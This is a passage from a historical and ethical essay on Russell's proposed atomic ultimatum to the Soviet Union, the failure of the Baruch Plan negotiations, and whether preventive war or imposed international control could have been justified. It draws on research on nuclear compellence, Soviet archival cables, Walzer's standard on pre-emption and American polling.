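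Soviet leaders had many reasons besides the bomb to be cautious. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the war, its economy was in ruins, and the United States could build far more of almost any weapon. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an atomic response when they made decisions about Berlin. Their restraint during the blockade is consistent with fear of the bomb, but we cannot tell from the blockade how much of that restraint was due to fear of the bomb.

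Soviet leaders worried about looking afraid of the atomic bomb. Stalin said publicly in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, although he took them very seriously in private. Molotov was deliberately stubborn at the London meeting of 1945 to show that the bomb would not intimidate him. The historian David Holloway, whom Avey follows, concludes that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise. If he is right, the monopoly could help keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe, but it also made Soviet leaders more likely to resist an ultimatum. An ultimatum would also have required Stalin to give up a bomb programme that he had started mainly to end his country's exposure to American bombs.

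### Later research on nuclear threats

Political scientists distinguish between deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, and compellence, which makes an opponent do something it does not want to do. Russell's ultimatum was an attempt at compellence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what an opponent refuses to hand over, and that using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm for the threat to be believable in most disputes.

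*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that developed this work, reports that demands by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other states. States with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. The count includes demands by nuclear states that never mentioned nuclear weapons, because many scholars believe that such weapons give a state influence even when it does not mention them. *Standoffs* was meant to test that view.

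The nuclear states had only ten successes, which at a rate of 20 per cent implies about fifty threats. Counting three more of those threats as successes would have raised the rate to 26 per cent and closed half the gap. Such judgements can be difficult. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some findings depended on arbitrary decisions, such as which side in the Cuban Missile Crisis counted as the challenger.

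Matthew Kroenig published a rival study in the same issue. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get what it wanted in a crisis, and on the blog Duck of Minerva he called this result strong and unambiguous. He also pointed out that the two studies measured different things. He counted who came out ahead, and that can be a state that successfully resists a demand. The United States came out ahead over Berlin by staying where it was, so Berlin can support Kroenig's finding without showing that an American ultimatum would have worked.

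Both studies face a selection problem, because governments choose when to make threats, what to demand, and when to resist. Another writer on Duck of Minerva illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a strong state demands 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, a weak one demands 30 per cent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong state gets three times as much. An opponent that expects to lose may also give way before anyone makes a threat, or avoid the dispute, and a list of threats would omit these cases. If fear of the bomb kept Stalin from trying to take more of Europe, Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures would not show it.

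Beardsley raised another version of the problem, which is that states with ambitions or dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons and may also face opponents who are harder to coerce. The low success rate could then reflect the disputes these states get into instead of the usefulness of their weapons.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that both sides of this debate have neglected how states select themselves into crises. When states can see a crisis coming and stay out of it, those that still enter are about equally determined, and nobody can predict the winner from their weapons. A target taken by surprise has had no chance to stay out, and a large nuclear advantage should help the state threatening it. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 per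 cent of the time.

An ultimatum on atomic control would have only partly surprised Stalin. He expected atomic blackmail from August 1945 and ordered a crash programme to build a bomb anyway, so he had already accepted some risk of American pressure. He had much less reason to expect a threat of war over the programme, because Truman never made one. On Downes and Glaser's theory, this partial surprise would have given the ultimatum a somewhat better chance of working than an ordinary threat in a crisis that both sides had chosen. The size of the demand would have made success less likely, since few states in any of these studies were asked to let foreigners run part of their industry and search their territory indefinitely.

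With the invented figures used earlier, a threat was better than waiting only if the chance of acceptance was above 30 per cent, or above 53 per cent if Kennan was right about the danger of a later war. Neither the 16 per cent nor the 30 per cent success rate exceeds either threshold. These rates cannot be applied directly to Stalin, but they do not support Russell's claim in his January 1948 speech that Soviet agreement was highly probable.

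### The prospects in 1946, 1948 and 1950 to 1954

In 1946 an attack would almost certainly have failed. American planners thought they might lose up to 35 per cent of their bombers, so only about six of the nine bombs might have reached their targets. The Soviet army would have been almost untouched, and the Americans could not have replaced the bombs quickly. A threat was more likely to work, because a few bombs were enough to worry the Soviet General Staff. But Truman did not yet know how small the stockpile was, so he could have issued an ultimatum without realising that it was largely a bluff. The historian Vojtech Mastny thinks Soviet intelligence knew accurately how many bombs the Americans had. If it knew this in 1946, Stalin might have recognised the bluff.

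By the summer of 1948 the United States could have destroyed parts of many Soviet cities over several weeks. But doing so would probably have started a war lasting years and lost it most of Western Europe. It might well have won in the end because its economy was so much larger, but only with armies it had not yet raised. A threat to defend Berlin was believable because the Americans were already there and Moscow could back down by reopening the roads. A threat to destroy the Soviet atomic programme would have been much less believable, because carrying it out would have meant sacrificing Western Europe to attack plants that the air force could not find.

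The American force improved greatly between 1950 and 1954. When the Korean War began, the United States had hundreds of bombs but no aircraft stationed abroad that were equipped to carry them, and Strategic Air Command doubted that it had enough fuel and suitable bases overseas. By 1953 it had jet bombers, more foreign bases and aircraft carriers that could launch atomic attacks. An attack in 1953 or 1954 would have had the best chance of crippling the Soviet Union, but it would also have been the first that the Soviets could answer with a substantial number of atomic bombs, certainly against Western Europe and possibly against American cities. Dingman notes that by early 1953 Eisenhower's advisers no longer debated whether a Soviet strike on the United States was possible, only how much damage it would do.

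Threats did not clearly become more effective as the arsenal grew. Truman's government again sent B-29s to Britain in July 1950 to show its determination, but China, which had no atomic bombs, had sent large armies into Korea by the end of November. Dulles later claimed that a nuclear warning to Beijing had helped end the war in 1953. Dingman considers the claim deceptive, and Stalin's death that March is another possible explanation for the armistice. Even if the warning helped, China only had to agree to stop fighting near the existing front line, far less than Russell had wanted the West to demand of the Soviet Union.

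## Whether different terms would have been accepted

Threats were unlikely to bring Stalin into a system of international control, but a better offer might have. There are two main explanations for why the talks failed. One is that Washington asked for so much, and kept its bombs for so long, that no Soviet government could have agreed. The other is that Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have refused any inspection good enough to stop him getting one. Both may be true. If only the first is right, a fairer American plan might have prevented the arms race, but if the second is right, it would only have made the Soviet refusal harder to defend.

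### Stalin's decision and Molotov's cables

Stalin committed himself to building a bomb before the United States had a control plan for him to reject. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, a State Defence Committee decree gave the Soviet project the highest priority and put it under a special committee headed by his security chief, Lavrentii Beria. Baruch proposed his penalties ten months later, so they cannot explain Stalin's decision. But the decree does not prove that Stalin would never have traded the project away. The United States also kept making bombs throughout the talks, and American officials did not regard this as evidence of their own bad faith.

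Soviet public statements do little to settle whether Moscow would have accepted different terms. In November 1945 Molotov told a Moscow audience, "We shall have atomic energy and many other things, too". The Spectator (1945) pointed out that this promise came in a passage about peaceful reconstruction, before he turned to foreign policy.

The cables between Molotov and Stalin from the last three months of 1946 are more useful because neither man was writing for the public. Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project, discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.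 At the end of the month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to keep the American monopoly.

On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

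Stalin accepted the word "inspection" quickly. In the cables that Holloway describes, he did not ask where the inspectors would go or what they could see, and he and Molotov did not discuss what would happen to the Soviet programme if the West agreed. Molotov justified the change by saying that the Americans were winning an argument. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative. This seems the best reading, although a Soviet government that wanted a ban on its own terms might have sent similar cables.

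The first explanation also has some support from the Soviet side. Skobeltsyn, who wanted a more active policy, warned in 1946 that an international control organisation would be "in reality, probably… American" (Holloway, quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). He was advising his own government, so the Soviet fear of a Western majority was at least partly sincere. Moscow also kept to its preferred order of steps. In a draft directive to the Soviet delegation in November 1948, a proposed system of production quotas was described as useless unless governments first banned the weapons.

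About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Historians often use the first half of this remark to show that American terms made no difference. The second half makes the remark weaker evidence for this, because it connects Stalin's refusal to what he expected of Truman. Gromyko took part in the negotiations, but he was recalling another man's intentions after four decades.

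Stalin was not very close to having a bomb when the UNAEC voted, although the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains the refusal by saying he was. The first Soviet test was 32 months away, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. By refusing, Stalin was therefore choosing several more years of exposure to American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think he could accept this because he expected to catch up, or to compensate with conventional forces, and did not greatly fear an arms race.

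### What Americans expected and what they would have given up

Some American officials expected the Soviets to refuse, but nobody polled officials, so we cannot tell from the surviving papers how many did. Some expected a refusal even before Baruch changed the terms. On 28 April 1946 the American embassy in Moscow sent a telegram, now in the State Department files, about a report that was apparently the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The embassy thought that Soviet disapproval was only to be expected, and that the Russians would not welcome any solution that failed to give them full technical data on atomic explosives and leave them free to use it without outside observation. This was an American guess about Soviet thinking, but it shows that the embassy's pessimism did not depend on Baruch's penalties.

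Fewer officials can be shown to have wanted a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think Baruch and his team did not try harder because they preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since having none would leave America dominant for decades. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock's suggestion that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. There is better evidence that officials were indifferent to failure than that they plotted to bring it about. Groves, for example, had been secretly buying up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of world output. If he believed that figure, he had little reason to make concessions.

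Many officials were willing to give up the bombs eventually, but on conditions that could have taken years to meet. When Baruch asked for advice in the spring of 1946, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that the United States should accept no treaty limiting its production of bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and an effective inspection system had been developed, tested and proved. The first condition had nothing to do with atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to sign the treaty with Japan in 1951, and the Allies could not agree on one with Germany in these years. Truman's position was simpler. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he refused to "throw away our gun" until he could be certain that no other country could arm itself against America.

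Even small departures from this position caused trouble in Washington. In December 1945 Byrnes took to Moscow a plan that let control move to the next stage before the previous one was complete, and he left out key passages on stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore the passages. This suggests that an American negotiator who offered Moscow a more generous order of steps would soon have lost his president's support.

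By 1947 the talks were continuing partly because neither side wanted to be blamed for ending them. State Department files record a meeting at which American officials decided not to move to end the talks, but to review their defence plans and their atomic relationship with Britain because the talks had so far failed.

### How historians explain the failure

Barton Bernstein's 1974 article "The Quest for Security" holds both governments responsible for the failure to agree, since neither would take the risks the other required. Larry Gerber, in *Diplomatic History* in 1982, pays more attention to American aims and treats the Baruch Plan as part of a wider effort to shape the postwar world. If Gerber is right, dropping Baruch's additions would have made less difference than Acheson hoped, because the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report also assumed that an order acceptable to Americans would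 be acceptable to everyone.

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), put more weight on the bomb itself. They argue that being without it was so dangerous that neither government could trust the other with an advantage in it. They regard Gromyko's plan as propaganda too, and think American policymakers wanted to make sure Moscow was blamed when the talks failed. Their account leaves the least room for better diplomacy, since the bomb would have caused the same distrust even with a friendlier negotiator.

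Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. They give most weight to inspection. A system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and one that the Soviet Union could safely accept would have missed a secret bomb programme. They also cite weak support in both capitals, worsening relations and confused policymaking. They think better policymaking alone would probably not have saved the talks, and that success would have needed something like a Soviet Union content with junior status, military parity between the two powers, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945.

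This verdict is convincing for the second half of 1946 but less secure for the autumn of 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say that the causes were interrelated and that the inspection problem produced much of the confusion and lack of support, so a change made early enough might have affected several causes at once. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have led to a different result. Particular alternatives are therefore worth testing, because some may have had a better chance than others.

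### A private approach in September 1945

Henry Stimson made the most specific proposal for a different kind of negotiation. In July 1945 he had wanted the Soviet Union to grant its citizens more liberty before America shared anything. By 11 September he had decided that Moscow would resent this demand enough to make agreement less likely. He proposed that the United States consult Britain and then approach the Soviet government directly. The three countries would stop making and improving bombs, and would share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. The United States would impound its existing bombs, provided all three countries agreed never to use one in war without the consent of the other two. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

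Stimson thought approaching Moscow directly was the most important part of his proposal, because the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference full of small countries. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviet Union get the bomb a little sooner, but he thought this less risky than negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

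Truman asked his Cabinet for written views after discussing Stimson's proposal on 21 September. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, supported the plan and pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that it did not involve revealing how to build the weapon. Acheson thought secrecy was futile and dangerous, according to the summary of his memorandum in NonProArchive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Another reply, also summarised there, expressed doubt that Russia could make a bomb and said that the public was unanimously against sharing the secret. Stimson had not proposed to share it, but his opponents could easily describe his plan that way.

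On 8 October Truman said publicly that the United States did not intend to tell other countries how to make atomic bombs. The next day, the Soviet news agency TASS mentioned the statement in a digest, which is in the University of Maryland collection. Truman and Byrnes then chose Vannevar Bush's plan to negotiate through the United Nations. According to OSTI, the plan spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance, which Byrnes found particularly attractive.

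Stimson's approach would have removed two Soviet objections, since no Western majority could have outvoted Moscow and the Soviet Union would have had an equal say over any use of the bomb. It would also have come before the spy scandal and the quarrel over Iran. But his memorandum did not mention inspection, so the Americans could not have checked whether Beria's committee, then three weeks old, had stopped work. Stalin would have had to give up his programme while the American bombs stayed on American soil, with only a promise that the United States would not use them without Soviet consent.

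The most likely good result of different terms was a longer period of direct talks, perhaps with a limited exchange of information, and the most likely bad one was an agreement that Stalin broke in secret. The best evidence would be records of what Stalin told Molotov before the Moscow conference of December 1945, especially any discussion of limits on the Soviet programme. Evidence that the Americans had prepared for Soviet acceptance would also matter, because it is not clear that Truman would have closed the plants.

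In November 1946 Ambassador Smith made a later attempt to reach Stalin privately. He asked to see him about atomic control and said that Truman attached great importance to the question. According to his report to Stalin, Deputy Foreign Minister Dekanozov (1946) told Smith that Stalin was on holiday. Both governments had by then committed themselves in public, so the attempt was a poor test of the approach Stimson had wanted.

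### The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme without penalties

If Truman had presented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report unchanged, the negotiators would not have spent months arguing about the veto. By Acheson's reasoning, the United States would have lost little, and the Soviet Union would have had one less reason to see the plan as a threat.

Most of what the Soviet Union disliked would have remained if the United States had proposed the Acheson-Lilienthal report instead of the Baruch Plan. Foreign surveyors would still have mapped Soviet uranium, an international authority would still have owned it, and the Americans would still have kept their bombs until late in the process. Zaidi and Dafoe note that when *Pravda* first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it concentrated on the plan's stages and asked why America could go on making bombs through most of them. Those stages came from the Acheson-Lilienthal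 report. Stalin also opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and the report required more of them than an ordinary inspection treaty would have.

The Soviet government would probably have rejected the unchanged report too. But the Americans would have learned more about Soviet intentions from that refusal than from the refusal of Baruch's plan, because the report contained no punishments. Soviet officials had several weeks to study the published report before Baruch spoke on 14 June. An internal Soviet assessment written that spring, before the penalties were added, would come close to settling whether they would have accepted it. Gromyko's instructions for his speech of 19 June would help to show which objections came first.

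### An early halt to American production

The United States could have stopped making bombs while the talks continued, which might have changed how other countries judged its intentions. In a July 1946 letter to Truman, reproduced by UC San Diego (1946), Wallace listed what those countries could see America doing since the war ended: spending $13 billion on its armed forces, testing bombs at Bikini, making more of them, building long-range bombers and seeking air bases across half the globe. He thought this must look to them as if Americans were only paying lip service to peace.

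In a classified memorandum of 4 October 1946, Baruch's scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, advised against stopping bomb manufacture (Wellerstein 2012, *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*). Tolman expected the Soviets to reply that production was continuing in secret, or that America already had a large stockpile. He also thought that stopping with great publicity and later starting again would seriously harm international relations.

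The first of these objections is strong, but it could have helped the American position. Tolman saw that if Moscow complained it could not verify the halt, it would be admitting that a ban needs inspectors. The American government could have pressed the point by inviting Soviet inspectors to its idle plants before asking to enter the Soviet Union. That would have reversed the order that made the Baruch Plan look one-sided. But it would also have shown Soviet engineers the plants they were trying to copy, and few in Washington would have accepted that.

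How much the United States would have given up depended on what it stopped. Wellerstein writes that it had no assembled bombs through 1947, only the nuclear material and other parts for them. It could have stopped assembling weapons and gone on making plutonium with almost no military loss, but Stalin would have had little reason to be impressed. Shutting down the reactors and separation plants would have been a real concession when the stockpile was so small. Even then, the existing stockpile would have remained, and Stalin had sped up his wartime bomb project after the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan.

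A halt alone was therefore unlikely to change his mind, though it would have weakened the Soviet argument that the talks were a cover for American rearmament. Any evidence that American production affected the pace of the Soviet project would most likely be in the records of Beria's committee. If the committee set its deadlines without regard to American production, a halt would have helped the United States mainly with public opinion. If its members hurried in response to each report of new American bombs, a halt in 1946 might have slowed the project somewhat, though it probably would not have led to an agreement.

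## Whether the danger could justify control without consent

If Stalin would have refused any inspection good enough to stop his programme, the West could have established international control only by forcing it on him. People who were ready to do that believed that atomic war was close to certain without a world authority, and that such a danger gave some governments the right to overrule another. They needed both beliefs to justify force, because even a well-founded fear of war does not establish who may act on it or what they may do to others.

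### Whether the forecast was wrong

Some forecasts had deadlines. The political scientist Scott Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes a witness named Culbertson, who warned a Senate committee during the atomic monopoly of two possible wars, neither of which happened. Culbertson said the capitalist world faced a preventive war against Russia within five or six years, and that if this war did not take place, a war with Communist Eurasia for control of the world would follow in fifteen or twenty.

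Russell usually gave no date for his forecast, and he held to it after he had given up the ultimatum. Lackey describes how Russell, in 1959, compared Cold War crises to a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve is disgraced. Russell thought governments might survive a few rounds, but that sooner or later neither side would swerve. Years of peace cannot fully refute a forecast that has no date, but they should make people less sure of it.

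Russell had earned some trust as a forecaster. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that atomic bombs would become cheaper and more destructive, that a fusion bomb would follow, and that the Soviet Union would have atomic bombs within a few years. He was right each time, and his forecast of the Soviet bomb was much better than Groves's. But his success in predicting physics and engineering gave little support to his prediction about what governments would do with the weapons. Lackey thinks the greatest weakness of Russell's 1959 book was its failure to analyze mutual deterrence. By the late 1960s each side could strike back after a surprise attack, which removed much of the reason to strike first.

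No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. We have only this one history to observe, and many different probabilities of nuclear war could have produced it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance was the same in each of the 77 years after the Soviet test of 1949.

| Chance of nuclear war in any one year | Chance of getting through 77 years without one | Chance of at least one |
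|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 32% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 3% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The peace since 1949 would be very unlikely if the yearly chance of war had been 5 per cent. Someone who began 95 per cent sure of that figure, and gave the other 5 per cent to a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent, should now be only about 35 per cent sure of it. But it is hard to tell from the record whether the yearly chance was 0.5 or 1 per cent, and the case for force could depend on the difference. In the invented example used earlier, attacking was better than waiting if a later war was more than about 43 per cent likely. The total chance of war passes that threshold at 1 per cent a year but not at 0.5 per cent. The opponents of preventive war may therefore have judged the odds correctly, or they may have taken a bad risk and been lucky.

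Two incidents are often cited as evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In his account, Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain came so close to firing it. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found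 no missiles.

If Orlov's memory is right, the outcome in 1962 depended on who was aboard. In 1979 it depended more on a safeguard, since the officers could consult other instruments. Both incidents show that the risk was above zero, but not how large it was. If a serious incident happens once every ten years and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is 1 per cent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. Nobody has a good way to choose between these figures, so counting near misses leaves much of the original disagreement unresolved.

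### When the forecaster is too sure

A leader in 1946 could not know how things would turn out and had to act on somebody's estimate, so the case for force depended heavily on how reliable that person's estimates were. Suppose, in the same invented example, that an adviser is 90 per cent sure war is coming. Waiting is then worth −26 and attacking 40. But if the events that such advisers call 90 per cent likely happen only 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 44, more than attacking, and the adviser has recommended an unnecessary war. The adviser may well be overconfident about victory too. If the chance of winning the early war is 60 per cent instead of 80, a later war has to be more than 57 per cent likely before attacking makes sense.

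Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, analysed about 200 occasions when American pollsters asked people whether they expected another world war. Expectations rose when news from the previous few months had been hostile, which is reasonable. They also varied with education. In his estimates for ordinary times, about 26 per cent of college-educated people and 42 per cent of those with only a grade-school education expected a world war within five years, although the groups hardly differed over the longer run.

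Temperament also seems to have mattered. Mueller confirmed an observation from the 1940s that many people who expected a world war within two years also expected a depression in the same period, though a world war would probably have prevented one. He also found that people who expected war were more likely to favour preventive war. This suggests that a strong feeling that war is coming is not very good evidence that it is. Russell and von Neumann both gave reasons for their views, however, and these findings do not show that either was merely gloomy.

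Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, rejected the argument that a country should fight early because war might come later anyway, saying that he could not look into Providence's cards (quoted by Silverstone). Bernard Brodie similarly called it an "inherently unprovable assumption" that American safety required a preventive war.

Advocates could answer that optimists may also be overconfident, and that a mistaken optimist could lose everything. If a later war would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 90, attacking is better than waiting whenever the chance of that war is above about 6 per cent, and even a badly overconfident adviser could be right that the chance is at least that high. But when a later war would do so much harm, the attack also has to end the danger permanently. A 5 per cent chance that the defeated country would rearm and fight the same war a generation later would reduce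 the value of attacking by 50 units, more than the original 40. The earlier doubts about governing a defeated Soviet Union and finding its uranium therefore matter most to people who expect a later war to be this destructive.

### An authority that would earn its acceptance

Most advocates did not deny that they would be overriding the Soviet government. They thought sovereignty was worth much less than what it put at risk. James Burnham, whom Silverstone quotes, argued that a sudden blow was "morally obligatory" if it would save lives and give a better chance of a workable world order. A longer and crueller war, he reasoned, was no more moral. But he acknowledged that his argument assumed there would be a war in any case.

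Russell also thought that people would come to accept an authority they had not chosen. In the Westminster School talk he said that the Western Alliance must stay uniquely powerful until the world "has been educated into a unified sanity" (quoted by Perkins). Blitz notes that in "The Ethics of War", written at the start of the First World War, Russell had held that some past wars of colonisation were justified because they advanced civilisation. In both cases he judged the use of force by what the world would be like afterwards, and did not require the consent of the people who would suffer it.

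Later acceptance gives some support to control imposed without consent. Many Germans and Japanese came to value institutions that the Allies had forced on them after 1945. But those countries had started wars and lost them, so the Allies did not need a forecast to justify occupying them. An authority that controlled the schools and all the atomic weapons would also have trouble finding out whether people had really accepted it, because nobody could safely refuse and the dead could not be asked. Almost any conqueror can claim that later generations will be grateful, so the claim is little help in deciding which conquests to allow.

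The Harmon committee's estimate of up to 2.7 million deaths gives some idea of how many people would have been killed without having any part in the decision. Soviet citizens had not chosen Stalin in a free election and could not have made him accept inspectors. Brodie, in the same passage, described the victims of a preventive war as mostly innocent of responsibility, and said that anyone who ignored morality would have to treat any number of foreign lives as nothing compared with one American's freedom from fear. Russell did count Russian deaths when he compared an early war with a later one. But the deaths in the early war would have been nearly certain and the West would have caused them, while the larger number in a later war depended on a forecast.

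John Foster Dulles wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power to decide" that mankind would benefit from an act that killed tens of millions. Russell might have answered that an alliance of democracies would decide, rather than one man, but the members of such an alliance answered only to their own voters. The UNAEC's vote for the American plan also did not authorise anyone to make war on a country that refused to sign it.

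A shared decision would also make a mistaken attack less likely. Suppose five governments each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they must attack. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41 per cent. This mattered little while only one country had atomic bombs, but the advocates were proposing a principle that the Soviet Union could soon have used too.

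### The Charter and the question of imminence

Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, signed in June 1945, requires members to refrain from the threat as well as the use of force against another state's territory or independence, so Russell's ultimatum was legally doubtful even before any attack. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Otherwise only the Security Council can authorise force, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Under the Charter, then, no one could lawfully impose atomic control on the Soviet Union without its consent.

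Advocates had a fair complaint about these rules. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, and most of them knew nothing about the bomb. A country that waited for an atomic attack might not be able to defend itself afterwards. The UNAEC recognised part of this problem in its report of December 1946, noting that a violation of the proposed treaty might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence. But this covered only action against countries that had joined the treaty and then broken it.

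Many lawyers have thought that self-defence also covers an attack that is plainly about to happen. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer went somewhat further and argued that a state may strike first if its enemy has shown an intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A government that merely fears a future change in the balance of power does not meet this standard, but Walzer thought Israel met it when it attacked Egypt in 1967. Silverstone also treats that attack as pre-emptive, and calls Israel's 1981 raid on an unfinished Iraqi reactor preventive. The Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid.

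The date of an expected attack matters, even if the harm would be the same, partly because circumstances may change before it comes. Stalin died in March 1953, and each side later built forces that could survive a first strike. Evidence of an enemy's intentions is also usually better when he is loading bombers than when he is building a laboratory. The advocates' best answer was that the last chance to stop the danger might come years before the danger itself, as it did during the atomic monopoly. Walzer's standard does not really solve this problem. He accepts that a state may sometimes wait too long, because the alternative would permit too many wars.

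Within months of the end of the war, according to Silverstone, the Joint Intelligence Committee recommended an atomic strike if Soviet industrial and scientific progress suggested a capacity for an eventual attack on the United States or for "defense against our attack". By that standard, better Soviet air defences could have been a reason to bomb the Soviet Union.

Walzer also allowed a country to do what is normally forbidden, even bomb civilians, in a "supreme emergency," when the danger is both extreme and imminent. His example was Britain when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany. Russell could argue that a Soviet-dominated world or a two-sided atomic war would be an extreme danger, but in 1946 neither was imminent.

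Blitz defends the idea of threatening war to prevent war by comparing it to NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian forces, which was meant to stop the killing of Albanians in Kosovo. NATO acted without the Security Council's authorisation, so the case suggests that some people will accept force that the Charter does not allow. But NATO was trying to stop abuses that were already happening, while the advocates in 1946 had only a prediction.

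### Making a threat when refusal is expected

Walzer's standard is about attacks, and Russell wanted to give Moscow a choice first. Whether this made a moral difference depends partly on what the choice was. Lackey wrote in 1984 that because the 1945 ultimatum demanded the surrender of national sovereignty, the distinction between threatening war and calling for it "virtually dissolves". Perkins calls this coarse, because joining the confederation would have been very different from being defeated in an atomic war. Perkins seems right, since a government can have a real choice even if accepting the terms means losing a good deal.

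A threat is harder to judge when the person making it expects a refusal. Perkins thinks there is a moral difference between advocates who expect agreement and those who expect war, but one of his own examples makes the difference look unclear. In June 1948 Russell wrote in a Swedish newspaper that a Soviet refusal of inspection was "all too likely", although he did not call for an ultimatum there. Perkins suggests that the phrase need not mean more likely than not. Someone might decline to play Russian roulette because it was all too likely that he would shoot himself, though the chance is only one in six.

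The example shows that a risk can be unacceptable well below 50 per cent. If carrying out the threat would kill 2.7 million people, a 10 per cent chance of refusal means 270,000 expected deaths and a 90 per cent chance means 2.43 million. The threat is much harder to justify at 90 per cent, but expected deaths rise steadily with the chance of refusal and do not jump at 50 per cent.

Unlike an attack without warning, a threat gives some chance of avoiding war, even if it will probably fail. But this does not show that the war would be justified. If the war would be unjustified, someone who sincerely makes the threat and expects a refusal is planning to do something wrong and hoping not to have to do it. The people of Leningrad would have been in nearly the same position whether or not a threat came first, since Stalin would have decided for them whether to accept the demand.

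Nuclear deterrence also relies on threatening to kill civilians, and Walzer reluctantly accepted it for as long as there was no other way to keep the peace. Defenders of deterrence can say that it requires the other side only to leave things as they are, and that they expect the other side to comply. Russell was asking for far more, but in December 1947 he thought Moscow would probably give way. By the time of his letter to Marseille the following May, he could no longer say that. His policy was then morally close to recommending an attack, though it still left the Soviet government a way out.

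### What Americans told the pollsters

The advocates could not claim that the American public supported them. In July 1950, a few weeks into the Korean War, Gallup asked, "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" Silverstone gives the result as 15 per cent yes, 79 per cent no and 6 per cent with no opinion.

In late August 1954, pollsters asked a question that came closer to the wasting-asset argument. They told respondents that "some people say we should go to war against Russia now", and do so "while we still have the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs", then asked whether they agreed or disagreed. This time 13 per cent agreed, 76 per cent disagreed and 11 per cent had no opinion.

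Most Americans opposed starting a war, but most also expected one. In October 1954 Gallup asked whether the United States and other Western countries "can continue to live more or less peacefully with the Russians" or whether "there is bound to be a major war sooner or later". War was expected by 64 per cent, a figure that TIME also reported, and peace by 23 per cent. If opinion had not changed much since August, at least 40 per cent of Americans must have both expected a major war and rejected starting one.

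The 64 per cent should not be taken too literally, because the question offered no answer between living peacefully and certain war. Mueller found that answers to such questions depended heavily on wording. When the Roper poll in the 1940s let people say there was a fairly good chance of avoiding a big war in the next 25 to 30 years, fewer people predicted a war in that period than usually predicted one within ten years. The two questions about starting a war were blunter, and the majorities against it were so large that different wording would probably not have reversed them.

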